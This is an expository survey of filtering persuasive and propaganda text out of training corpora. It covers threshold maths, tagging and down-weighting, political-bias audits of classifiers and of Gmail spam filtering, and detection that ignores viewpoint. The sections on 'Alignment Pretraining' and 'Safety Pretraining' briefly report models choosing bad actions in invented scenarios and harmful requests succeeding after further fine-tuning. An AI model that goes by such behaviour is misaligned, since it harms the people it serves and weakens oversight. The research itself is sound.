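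The method depends on informative scores. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, sampling in proportion to the score narrowed the margin of error by about 46%, but using the fourth power of the score made the margin almost three times as wide as with the plain score. With such extreme weights, a single low-scoring violation represents a huge number of others.

Calm propaganda may get low scores from any detector of persuasive style, so it helps to use a different, stronger model for this check. Suppose such a model reads 100,000 random unflagged pages, and people review every page it flags and confirm that 18 are persuasive. That scales to about 178 misses across all the unflagged pages, which puts the first detector's recall at about 91%, probably between 87% and 95%. This estimate is slightly high because the stronger model will have missed some persuasive pages too.

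### Choosing a threshold

The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If p is the probability that a page is persuasive, flagging it makes sense when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Someone building a training set might decide that keeping one persuasive page is four times as bad as losing one ordinary page. They would then remove any page with more than a 20% probability of being persuasive. A moderator who removes posts automatically might decide that a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as a miss, which raises the threshold to 90%.

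A classifier's score is often not the probability that a page in the corpus is persuasive. Suppose half the pages in its training data were persuasive, and it gives a page a score of 0.9. On similar data, the odds that the page is persuasive would be 9 to 1. In a corpus where only 0.2% of pages are persuasive, those odds must be multiplied by 0.2/99.8, which brings the probability down to 1.8%. The page would need a score of about 0.992 to reach even 20%, so a default threshold of 0.5 would flag far too many pages.

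O'Brien and colleagues had the opposite priority, since the model might learn something dangerous from a missed document. They set their classifier's threshold at 0.0105, which removed 4.96% of documents from the last stage of training. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2.02%.

### What to do with a flagged page

Deleting every flagged page is the simplest option and does the most damage to ordinary pages. In the first example, it removes more than five ordinary pages for each persuasive one. These are only 1% of the ordinary pages in the corpus, but they are the ones that resemble persuasion, such as editorials, speeches and histories of propaganda.

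Deleting only the flagged part of a page preserves more useful text than deleting the whole page. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a system for cleaning web text, reports that removing only the bad lines kept more text and produced better models than rejecting whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports a similar result with medical text. Filtering individual words and parts of words reduced a model's medical knowledge as much as filtering whole documents did, with less damage to its knowledge of biology.

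This would work for the recycling guide that ends with a campaign appeal, since a builder could cut the last 15 sentences and keep the other 85. It would work less well for the Northfield page, because persuasion depends on how sentences work together. Removing the word "toxic" from that page would still leave an argument against the incinerator.

Down-weighting makes flagged pages appear less often in training. If a builder keeps each flagged page with 25% probability, the corpus retains about 450 of the 1,800 flagged persuasive pages and 2,500 of the 9,980 ordinary ones. The probability can also depend on the score, so that the corpus keeps most of the doubtful pages and few of those that are almost certainly propaganda. This avoids a sharp cut-off, but any page left out by chance is still lost.

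Tagging keeps the whole page and adds a marker that identifies it as persuasive, so wrongly tagging a page does less harm than wrongly deleting it. However, if 85% of the tagged pages are ordinary, the model can't learn much about persuasion from the tag. A builder could instead tag pages with known facts, such as who owns the outlet, which doesn't require a persuasion detector.

Human review gives the best decisions, but reviewers rarely have enough time for it. At two minutes per page, the 11,780 pages that the single detector flags would take about 390 hours to review, and the 2,785 pages from the cascade would take about 93. For a corpus of a billion pages, even the cascade's output would take 93,000 hours, or about 50 working years, so people can only check samples or the pages that matter most.

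### What filtering does to the trained model

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of comparison that the makers of TildeOpen couldn't afford, though with a much smaller model. To test whether AI systems behave worse after training on text about AI systems that behave badly, they trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text from which they had removed most discussion of AI.

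The researchers wrote their word list by hand and favoured recall. Some terms, such as "Skynet", were enough to remove a document, while others, such as "robot", counted only if the document also contained a negative word such as "kills". They aimed to catch all 230 relevant documents in a labeled set while removing less than 10% of the training data. The finished list flagged 9.30% of the main training data, and they replaced the flagged documents with repeats of documents that had passed.

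The full recall on those 230 documents is less impressive because the researchers designed the list to achieve it, and they accepted many false positives. Technical terms such as "neural networks" triggered the filter most often. The list also includes "transformer", so the filter presumably removes articles about electricity substations too. The researchers consider the filter unsuitable for models that people will use.

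Yet the two models did about equally well on seven tests of general ability, with averages of 0.48 for the filtered model and 0.49 for the other. This shows that removing 9% of the text needn't hurt scores in reading, reasoning and arithmetic. It doesn't show that over-filtering is harmless, because these tests would barely detect a loss of knowledge about the removed topic. A model trained without editorials might be much worse at explaining a political dispute, even if its arithmetic didn't suffer.

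Filtering reduced the behaviour it targeted. When asked to choose between two actions in invented scenarios, the unfiltered model chose the bad one 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. Adding text worked better. A third model, trained on the unfiltered data plus about 1% of artificial documents in which AI systems behave well, chose the bad action 9% of the time. The researchers had based these documents on the test questions, but the rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on questions they had held back.

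Doing the same for propaganda would mean adding good accounts of the disputed subjects, and somebody would have to decide what those accounts conclude. A builder who generates millions of documents to move a model toward a political position is, by most definitions, producing propaganda.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) makes a more general case against deletion. In its experiments, large models trained for long enough tolerated poor text and even benefited from documents whose words had been shuffled. This is a good reason not to delete a page just because it is badly written, but it doesn't apply to propaganda in the same way. Shuffled text contains no argument, whereas the state media articles in the experiment by Waight and colleagues changed a model's answers about China.

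### Training on tagged text

The best evidence on tagging comes from research on harmful text, such as hate speech and instructions for crimes. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on several versions of the same web data. They then trained the models further on harmless maths problems, which tends to weaken safety training, and measured how often each model went along with harmful requests.

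| Training data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safe text plus harmful text rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The same plus examples of refusing | 25.1% |
| The same plus lessons on why the content is harmful | 20.0% |
| With tags on harmful passages as well | About 8% |

Deleting everything but the safest text made the model slightly worse, perhaps because it had never seen the kind of content it was supposed to refuse. To tag harmful passages, the researchers inserted a special marker at random points in each one, covering 5% of its length. A model trained this way can estimate, as it writes, how likely the marker is to come next. The program can then drop the continuations where the marker is most likely.

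The experiment always combined the tags with the rewritten text and the added lessons, so it doesn't show how well the tags would work alone. Refusing a harmful request is also different from answering a political question fairly. A model that learned from tagged propaganda might recognise the style and still absorb the claims. A fairly simple test would be to repeat the experiment on Chinese state media with tagged and untagged copies of the same articles, and compare the answers.

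### Whose text the filters remove

Overall test scores also don't show whose mentions a filter removes from the data. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to English pages from an August 2024 web crawl. They identified people named on the pages, looked up their gender and origin, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. "Post-colonial" here means people with origins in former colonies, including minorities such as African Americans.

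| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list of obscene words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase list of hateful words | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText, a toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, a toxicity classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
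| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The first five filters look for harmful language. Within each origin group, all of them removed mentions of women at least as often as mentions of men, and profanity-check removed mentions of Western women four times as often as mentions of Western men. Subject matter is part of the reason, since the occupation these filters removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the most common occupations before filtering. The figures cover people mentioned on the pages, so they don't show whether the filters also remove more text written by women.

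Even filters with the same purpose can flag very different sentences, so the choice of filter matters a great deal. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText flagged as harmful. The last two filters, which look for good writing, don't remove harmful text particularly well. The one based on Reddit kept 55% of all sentences, but 69% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful.

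## Measuring whether false positives fall more on one political side

A filter can remove more of one political side's pages than the other's, just as it can remove pages about some groups more often than pages about others. An auditor checking for this has to choose what to count, because three reasonable measures can lead to different conclusions.

Suppose a detector checks 10,000 pages from each of two political sides, and 10% of side A's pages and 20% of side B's are meant to persuade. The detector has 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate on both sides.

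| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive pages | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Correct flags | 800 | 1,600 |
| False flags | 450 | 400 |
| All flags | 1,250 | 2,000 |
| Flag rate | 12.5% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 64% | 80% |

Both sides can accurately complain about the detector, even though its error rates are the same for each. It flags 60% more of side B's pages than of side A's, but more than a third of its flags on side A's pages are wrong, compared with a fifth on side B's.

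The flag rate is the easiest measure to obtain because it requires no human labels, but it mixes the detector's mistakes with real differences between the sides. The false-positive rate matters most to an honest writer, while precision matters most to a reviewer deciding how far to trust a flag.

### Why equal error rates and equal precision conflict

Adjusting the detector can't satisfy both sides. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why in 2017, in a paper on scores that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Applied to persuasion, the identity in that paper is

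false-positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

The false positive rate is the share of non-persuasive pages that the detector flags, and it can be calculated from precision, recall and the base rate of persuasive pages. Recall times the base rate gives correct flags as a share of all pages. Multiplying this by (1 − precision) / precision, the number of false flags per correct flag, gives false flags as a share of all pages. Dividing by 1 − base rate then gives the false positive rate. Recall is 0.8 for both sides. Side A has a precision of 0.9 and a base rate of 0.36, so its false positive rate is 0.1/0.9 × 0.36/0.64 × 0.8, or 5%. Side B has a precision of 0.8 and a base rate of 0.2, so its rate is 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8, which is also 5%.

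The first fraction depends only on what each side publishes. It is 1/9 for side A and 1/4 for side B, so if precision and recall are the same for both sides, side B's false-positive rate must be 2.25 times side A's. Lowering side B's precision to 64% without changing recall would mean making the detector worse on side B, with 900 false flags instead of 400. Reaching 64% while keeping both false-positive rates at 5% would mean reducing side B's recall to 36%.

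The only useful exception is a detector that never produces a false positive. No persuasion detector is that accurate or nearly so, so its builder has to choose which measures to equalise. For a filter that deletes pages, the best choice is probably the false-positive rate and recall, because they measure what share of each side's non-persuasive and persuasive pages the filter deletes, regardless of how much persuasion that side publishes.

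### Changing the party and keeping the text

The most direct test for political bias changes only the party that supposedly wrote a text. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, did this with 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos, such as "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". Four language models each labeled every statement as positive, negative or neutral about immigration five times, once with no party named and once with each of four party names. The table shows how three of the names changed the labels, in percentage points, compared with naming no party.

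| Party named | "Positive" labels | "Negative" labels |
|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | +13.9 | −10.9 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 | −5.6 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 | +17.2 |

The fourth name, that of the centre-right People's Party, made the labels slightly more negative.

In the original experiment, which Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer published in 2018, ten human coders labeled the same statements. The names of the Greens and the Freedom Party swayed the coders in the same directions as the models, but the names of the two centrist parties made no clear difference. After accounting for differences between statements, Vallejo Vera and Driggers estimated that the Green name made a "positive" label 46 percentage points more likely for the models and 22 points more likely for people.

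The models were not obviously wrong. A "modern and objective" policy could mean almost anything, but from an anti-immigration party it probably means fewer immigrants, so a model that considers the party may understand the statement better. This defence doesn't work for detecting persuasive form, because the same words are a slogan whoever writes them. It partly works for persuasive intent, because who published a text is good evidence of its purpose. Anyone running this test on a persuasion detector should therefore first decide whether the detector should use the source.

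The four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not hold for current models, but the test is easy to repeat. It only detects bias that a name triggers. Testing whether a detector reacts to one side's arguments requires matched pairs of texts with similar rhetoric and opposite viewpoints.

A classifier can also learn to react to names without anyone intending it. Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024), in *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*, audited a Polish model from their own laboratory that rates how positive a text is, from 0 to 100. They entered the bare names of 24 politicians, which express no emotion, but the scores ranged from 42.3 to 56.6. After controlling for gender, politicians from the ruling United Right alliance scored lowest, and those from the other four groups scored between 3 and 6 points higher on average. Party and gender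 together explained about two thirds of the variation in scores.

The researchers then deleted the training texts that mentioned these politicians and trained a second model. The differences between parties shrank, and those that remained could be due to chance, since there were only 22 politicians (p = 0.08). So the first model had evidently learned much of its bias from those texts. The annotators may have been biased, or the texts may really have been angrier about the government.

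Plisiecki and colleagues recommend word lists as a neutral alternative. A list without names would at least treat all politicians alike. But if it includes "regime", it will flag more text from whichever side uses that word more often, even if the people who wrote the list had no political aim.

Nationality can have the same effect as a party name. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' agreement with the same political statements varied with whether the prompt gave the author's country as China, the United States or France. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, found that models favored particular countries' accounts of historical events. Simple instructions to avoid bias had little effect. When the researchers swapped the countries' labels, the bias sometimes grew, although some models detected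 the mismatch.

### Bias from general training

A detector can also acquire a political bias before anyone labels an example of persuasion. Shangbin Feng and colleagues tested this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) by giving copies of RoBERTa extra training on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning news and social media posts. They then fine-tuned the copies on the same labeled examples of hate speech and misinformation.

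The copies differed only modestly in overall accuracy, but they made different mistakes. Copies with left-leaning training were better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ people, while copies with right-leaning training were better at detecting it against men and white people. When detecting misinformation, copies trained to lean one way tended to be stricter with outlets that leaned the other way.

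All the copies learned from the same labels, so careful labeling would not have removed the difference. Feng and colleagues deliberately made the extra training one-sided. Ordinary training data is more mixed, but Ceron and colleagues still found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in it.

Language models' ratings of news outlets are harder to interpret. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) cites work by Rotaru and colleagues in which models rated left-leaning outlets as more credible and objective than right-leaning ones. This would be a bias only if the outlets were equally credible, so a tester needs an outside standard of credibility. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared three models' ratings with those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. But if those raters lean to one side, a model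 that copies them will appear unbiased.

Hagendorff argues that a model trained to be honest and harmless will inevitably lean left, partly because it will reject false claims about climate change and vaccines, which are more common on the far right. Even if that is true, it doesn't justify a political lean in a persuasion detector, because both true and false claims can appear in either neutral or manipulative text.

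*Through the LLM Looking Glass* (Kennedy, Imani and colleagues, 2025) had seven small open models write a Democratic and a Republican article on each of 1,000 topics, then choose the one they preferred without being told which was which. Phi-4 chose its Democratic article 76% of the time, and Command R+ did so 52% of the time. But each model judged its own writing, so Phi-4 may write better Democratic articles. Its preference also doesn't show that it wrongly flags more Republican pages, which would have to be tested separately.

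### Few tests of persuasion detectors themselves

Almost nobody has published false-positive rates by political side for a propaganda or persuasion detector. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises research on language models as detectors. One group found that models tend to label text as propaganda when it isn't, and another found systematic bias across models when they judge propaganda with anti-American sentiment. Neither finding compares errors on left-wing and right-wing texts.

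The closest test of whether false positives fall more on one political side used BASIL, the dataset of American news articles with hand-marked bias. *Context in Informational Bias Detection* (2020) reports that a RoBERTa model had an F1 of 0.43 on right-leaning articles and 0.41 on left-leaning ones. The share of biased sentences was about the same on both sides. But one group had only about 320 biased sentences and the other about 390, so the 0.02 gap could easily be chance.

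F1 is also the wrong measure for this purpose. A detector with 60% recall and 30% precision on one side, and 30% recall and 60% precision on the other, has the same F1 on both, even though it would raise far more false alarms on the first side.

Anyone with a labeled test set could fill this gap fairly cheaply by recording which side each text favors and counting false flags separately.

### Political email and spam filters

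The best-documented case from real use is spam filters, which sort a great deal of political persuasion, although they aren't persuasion detectors. People have argued for years about whether they treat the parties equally. For *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (2022), Iqbal, Khan and colleagues opened 102 new accounts on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, subscribed them to emails from candidates in the 2020 US elections, and collected 318,108 emails in five months. In the 22 untouched accounts on each service, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican emails and 8.2% of Democratic ones to spam. Outlook sent 75.4% of Republican emails and 95.8% of Democratic ones to spam, and Yahoo's rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democrats.

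Whether these figures are false-positive rates depends on how spam is defined. If subscribing to a mailing list means wanting the emails, every email in a spam folder was put there by mistake, and Gmail's false-positive rate was eight times as high for Republicans. But Google defines spam as anything the user doesn't want, and an account that never opens its emails gives no evidence that its user wants them, so under that definition the figures measure only how often emails were marked as spam.

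The researchers also checked whether differences between the two parties' emails would explain the gap in spam rates. They paired Republican and Democratic emails with similar length, links, capital letters and other features, then paired emails by topic. Matching on some topics reduced Gmail's gap by about 17 percentage points, though it was still over 40 points. The gap shrank because almost all Republican emails about subjects such as Senator Lindsey Graham went to spam, and few Democratic emails covered those subjects.

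Matching emails by content doesn't account for how campaigns send them or how other recipients react. Iqbal and colleagues thought the sending servers were unlikely to matter, because over 80% of each party's emails came through four large mailing companies. But they couldn't see how many other users had marked a campaign's emails as spam, and users' actions clearly affect Gmail's filtering. In the four Gmail accounts where the researchers repeatedly moved everything from spam to the inbox, the spam rate fell to 5.3% for Republican emails and zero for Democratic emails.

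Republican committees complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), arguing that the filter amounted to an illegal contribution to Democrats. According to the FEC's *MUR 7991* (2023), Google replied that its filters apply to all bulk senders regardless of politics and depend heavily on user feedback, and that the two parties' emails were not identical. Google also objected that the researchers had used only 34 Gmail accounts. That objection is weak, because the filter treated the 22 untouched accounts much alike, so more accounts would probably have given a similar result. The point about user feedback is stronger, because the researchers couldn't measure that feedback.

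The commission found "no reason to believe" that Google had broken the law, because the filter served a commercial purpose. It noted that Google hadn't specifically explained the gap, and that the research showed only a correlation. The researchers had written that they had no reason to think the bias was deliberate.

The Republican National Committee (RNC) also sued Google. It alleged that its emails stopped going to spam once it filed the lawsuit, even though it was sending more of them, according to *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog. In January 2026 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case on legal grounds, including that the RNC wasn't a Gmail user (Ninth Circuit, *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc*, 2026). Neither the commission nor the court tested whether the filter was biased.

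The dispute resumed in 2025 over links to WinRed, the main Republican fundraising platform. Andrew Ferguson, then chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned Google in *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (2025) that partisan filtering might break consumer law. His letter relied mainly on press reports and was not an official finding. Google replied that its filters "apply equally" regardless of ideology, according to TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with "partisan" spam filters*.

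One of those press reports, *FTC claims Gmail filtering Republican emails threatens "American freedoms"*, described something close to a party-name experiment. A consulting firm reportedly sent emails through Gmail that were identical except that one linked to WinRed and the other to ActBlue, the Democratic platform. Gmail reportedly treated only the WinRed version as suspicious. Unlike a party name, a link is also tied to the platform's record as a sender.

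*GOP Cries Censorship Over Spam Filters That Work* (Krebs on Security, 2025) reports that, according to experts who track spam, filters blocked WinRed's emails more often than ActBlue's because of how WinRed sent them. Emails with WinRed links hit spam traps about four times as often as ActBlue's in late July 2025, according to a summary in the Washington Examiner's *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam*. A spam trap is an address that no real person uses, so emails that reach one suggest a careless or purchased mailing list.

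So behaviour probably did differ, but the filters may still have treated some Republicans unfairly. Barrabi (2026), in *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*, reports that Google stopped using an outside blocklist in September 2025 because it was wrongly flagging emails. Blocking by sender has the same weakness as labelling text by its outlet. A careful campaign that uses WinRed may have its emails sent to spam because of how other WinRed customers behave.

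Barrabi also describes research by Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell, who estimated that spam filtering on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo cost Republicans 142,126 first-time donations in 2025, worth $117 million. That is over $800 per donation, which seems high for a first online gift unless the total includes later ones. The estimate includes losses on Outlook, which had filtered Democrats more harshly in 2020. A filter's political lean can evidently change within a few years, so one audit isn't enough.

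A Google program that began on September 8, 2026 lets political committees avoid Gmail's usual spam filtering if they verify their identity, meet security requirements and keep their spam rate below 0.3% (Horne, 2026, *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political fundraising emails*).

### When one side behaves differently

Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2024 that a political gap in suspensions can reflect real differences in behavior. They studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Users who had shared the hashtag #Trump2020 were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later as those who had shared #VoteBidenHarris2020. But Trump supporters had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, so a rule that suspended people for sharing such links, regardless of their politics, would have suspended more Trump supporters.

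This argument depends on who decides which sites are low-quality. If left-leaning fact-checkers decided, the difference in behaviour could reflect only their opinion of conservative news. So the researchers repeated the comparison with ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and then with ratings from Republicans alone. Trump supporters still shared more low-quality news by both sets of ratings, which is hard to attribute to raters' hostility to conservatives. Seven other datasets, together covering 16 countries, showed similar patterns.

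The politically balanced raters rated whole sites, so a user who shared an accurate article from a distrusted site still counted as sharing low-quality news. Balancing also doesn't remove prejudices that both sides share, such as a prejudice against unfamiliar sites. The research shows that a neutral rule could have produced unequal suspensions, but it can't show that Twitter applied one. Differences in behaviour could account for most of the gap in suspensions, and biased enforcement for the rest.

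Community Notes lets users of X (formerly Twitter) add corrections to individual posts, which avoids the problem of rating whole sites. X shows a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In 2025 Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand reported that these notes had flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. They found no meaningful surplus of Republican users on X that could explain the difference.

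However, volunteers choose which posts to write notes about, and they may pay more attention to one side's popular accounts. One side may also have more flagged posts because it posts more often or reaches more people. The size of the gap depends on how researchers define the sides. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) used a language model to classify posts by their content rather than by their author's party. Its sample had 1,360 right-leaning posts and 904 left-leaning ones, a ratio of only 1.5.

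These findings concern misinformation, not persuasion, and the pattern for emotional language may be the reverse. *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints* (2025) reports that left-leaning American media used more emotionally intense language than centrist media (p = 0.032), with no significant difference between the other two pairs of groups. With three comparisons, that p-value is weak evidence. But if the difference is real, an unbiased detector of loaded language would flag more left-leaning articles than centrist ones.

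An auditor can try to separate bias in the detector from real differences in what each side writes by comparing false-positive rates. If one side just writes persuasive pages more often, a larger share of its pages will be flagged, but non-persuasive pages from both sides should be wrongly flagged at the same rate.

Biased labels can make this test misleading. Suppose the people who label side A's pages make some of the same mistakes as the detector and mark 200 of its 450 false flags as persuasive. The audit then counts 250 false flags among 8,800 pages labelled ordinary, a false-positive rate of 2.8%. The true rate is still 5%, but the detector appears to favour side A. This error is most likely when the same people label both the training data and the audit.

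### How to run an audit

The auditor should first decide which political side each page is on, without looking at the flags. This is difficult because, in most of the datasets that Volf and Simko collected, the political label is based on a rating of the whole outlet, and "left" and "right" largely mean close to the American Democrats and Republicans.

Automatic tools can also recognise one side better than the other. *Mapping the Media Landscape* (2024) describes a tool that infers an outlet's politics from its connections to other websites. Its F1 was 0.85 for right-leaning outlets and 0.71 for left-leaning ones. If such a tool recognised only the most partisan left-wing outlets, the left-wing sample would contain unusually heated pages. It is safer to have people assign the sides, or at least to check a few hundred of the tool's decisions by hand.

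Next, raters from both sides should judge whether each page is persuasive, without seeing its outlet or the detector's output. Hinterreiter found that readers judge bias less accurately in statements they agree with, so the auditor should record each rater's politics. The auditor can then calculate the false-positive rates three times, using labels from the left-wing raters, the right-wing raters and the whole group. If side A's pages have the higher rate in all three, rater bias is unlikely to be the cause.

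The number of pages to label depends on how small a difference matters. These sample sizes give an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists:

| True false-positive rates | Non-persuasive pages needed per side |
|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | About 430 |
| 5% and 7.5% | About 1,500 |
| 5% and 6% | About 8,100 |

As with estimates of the true share, labeling flagged pages takes less work than labeling a random sample. In the opening example, labeling 300 of side A's 1,250 flagged pages would give an estimated precision of 64%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. About 9,000 of side A's pages aren't persuasive, so the estimated false-positive rate would be 5%, with a margin of about 0.75 points. A random sample would need over 3,000 non-persuasive pages for the same margin. The auditor also has to label a few hundred unflagged pages to check the figure of 9,000, and more than that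 to compare recall between the two sides.

The results need confidence intervals. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 60 of 1,000 ordinary pages from side A and 45 of 1,000 from side B. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 3.5, which doesn't prove the detector either biased or fair. It is better to set a limit in advance, such as 2 points, and call the detector fair only if the whole interval is within that limit in both directions. Here the interval extends past 2 points, so the auditor would have to label more pages.

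Treating pages from the same site as independent makes the interval too narrow, because a detector that misjudges one of them will probably misjudge others. If 1,000 pages come from 50 sites, with 20 pages each and a modest correlation of 0.1 between errors on the same site, they provide only as much information as about 345 independent pages. The spam research has the same limitation, since its 318,108 emails came from only 236 candidate subscriptions. Labeling pages from more sites, with fewer pages from each, is therefore better.

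The auditor should also compare the sides within each topic. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of ordinary pages about the economy and 10% of those about immigration, whichever side they come from. If three quarters of side A's ordinary pages are about the economy and the rest are about immigration, and side B's proportions are the reverse, the overall false-positive rates are 4% for side A and 8% for side B. Both sets of rates are worth publishing, because the rates by topic show that the detector needs work on immigration, and the overall rates show how much more often side B's ordinary pages are wrongly flagged until that is fixed.

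The political sides being compared have to fit the country and the topic. In India, Afroz and colleagues had annotators record whether an article favored the government or the opposition. For news about a war, comparing the countries involved makes more sense than comparing left and right.

In the Polish audit by Plisiecki and colleagues, the lowest-scoring politicians belonged to the United Right, but those from Konfederacja, another right-wing party, scored about as high as the centrist opposition. An auditor who grouped both parties as "right-wing" would have underestimated the bias against the United Right and wrongly concluded that the model was biased against Konfederacja.

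## Whether persuasion can be detected without detecting viewpoint

An audit can show that a detector makes more mistakes on one side's pages than on the other's, but not whether a better detector would avoid this or whether every judgement about persuasion is partly a judgement about politics. The answer depends on which of three senses of "without detecting viewpoint" is meant.

In the definitional sense, the label shouldn't specify a side. "Uses an appeal to fear" meets this requirement, but "pro-Russian propaganda", the label in HQP, doesn't. In the statistical sense, the detector's scores across many equally persuasive texts should be independent of viewpoint. For a yes-or-no detector, this means equal recall and equal false-positive rates on both sides, which is one of the fairness measures in the previous section. In the causal sense, changing a single page's viewpoint and nothing else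 should leave its score the same.

A detector can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose it tends to flag long pages, and side A's writers write longer ones. Changing a page's viewpoint wouldn't change its length, so the detector passes the causal test. But it fails the statistical test because it wrongly flags more of side A's ordinary pages. A neutral definition doesn't guarantee that a detector will pass either test, because annotators' politics can affect how they apply any label.

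### Techniques that any side can use

The case that persuasion can be detected separately from viewpoint rests mainly on lists of techniques like the one by Da San Martino and colleagues. Name calling can have any target. Their examples include "Republican congressweasels", and a worked example for annotators shows someone calling Democrats "babies". Most of the corpus comes from right-wing outlets, but it contains techniques used both for and against Donald Trump. In one passage, which annotators marked as flag-waving, Trump calls the Democrats on an investigation a disgrace to the USA. In another, which they marked as whataboutism, the writer mentions that Trump avoided military service and now beats the war drums over North Korea.

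*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 38 techniques that can slant a chatbot's answers, with a note on which side each one favours. Almost none of the notes specify a fixed side. For example, scare quotes count against whichever viewpoint's terms appear inside them. One exception is false balance, giving a fringe view the same weight as a consensus view, because someone first has to decide which view is fringe.

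Most of these labels therefore pass the definitional test. The objections concern what happens when people apply them.

### Objections from words, facts and interests

Opponents of the American estate tax call it the "death tax". The phrase is loaded and also reveals the writer's position, so a detector that learns to recognise such loaded language also learns to recognise the position. Phan and colleagues list this kind of labelling as a technique, with "death tax" and "illegal alien" among their examples.

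A program can separate what a phrase refers to from its political slant, but this doesn't help a persuasion detector much. *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?* (2020) describes a method that splits the numbers representing a word into two sets, one for reference and one for slant. In the dispute over unlimited campaign donations, one side talks about "political speech" and the other about "campaign spending". After the split, the similarity of the two phrases fell by only 0.02 in the reference set but by 0.81 in the slant set. A detector that used only the reference set would ignore viewpoint, but it would also miss loaded language such as "death tax", because the emotional force of that phrase is in its slant.

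Detecting persuasion separately from viewpoint requires a detector to treat comparable words alike, even if the words themselves express a viewpoint. If it flags "death tax", it should also flag "a giveaway to dead billionaires' children". An annotation guide can list such pairs, but its writers still have to choose the neutral term. Always using the legal name would be consistent, but each side would object to some of the results. The rule would make "estate tax" neutral, which would please the left, and "alien" neutral, which would please the right, because American immigration law uses that word.

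The second objection is that annotators need some view of the facts to apply labels such as exaggeration. This is true, but the labels it most obviously affects are a small part of the 2019 corpus. Exaggeration, causal oversimplification, the black-and-white fallacy, red herring and straw man depend most clearly on outside facts or on what an opponent really said, and together they make up 1,001 of the 7,485 instances, or 13%. Researchers could drop all five and keep most of the data, though some of the remaining instances would still depend on facts. One of the corpus's examples of loaded language is "a worldwide storm of outrage", which might be a fair description if the outrage was worldwide and fierce.

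Annotators can also rely on facts without adopting a viewpoint. Anyone can look up whether the Northfield bypass cost £11 million, and supporters and opponents of the incinerator will find the same answer. The objection is serious only where the two sides disagree about the facts, as with vaccine safety. In such cases, annotators could at least record which fact they relied on, so that someone who later rejects it can find the affected labels.

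The third objection is that some labels depend on whose interests a text serves. In the French experiment by Faye and colleagues, an article counted as propaganda if it was biased and seemed "to serve above all the interests of a state or organization". The definition names no state, so it too passes the definitional test. An article promoting French arms exports could qualify as easily as a pro-Russian one. The annotators also had separate labels for exaggeration, false information and vilifying people, so a later user can discard the label about interests and keep the others.

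In practice, annotators still have to guess who benefits in order to apply the label, and almost any article about a war benefits some state. The six annotators included the people who designed the experiment. Their "propaganda" labels correlated strongly with their "exaggeration" labels, which the researchers cite as a reason to study propaganda through its style. But half of the articles came from propaganda sites and half from newspapers. Any two labels that are common in one half and rare in the other will correlate overall, even if they are unrelated within each half. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether the annotators were responding to an article's style or to the side it took.

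### Propaganda that doesn't argue

These replies concern persuasion that has a recognisable form, but some propaganda has none. For example, a state news agency might report accurately and calmly on a rival country but cover only its strikes, floods and murders. The evidence of intent is then in the selection of stories across many reports, and a detector that ignored viewpoint completely would miss it.

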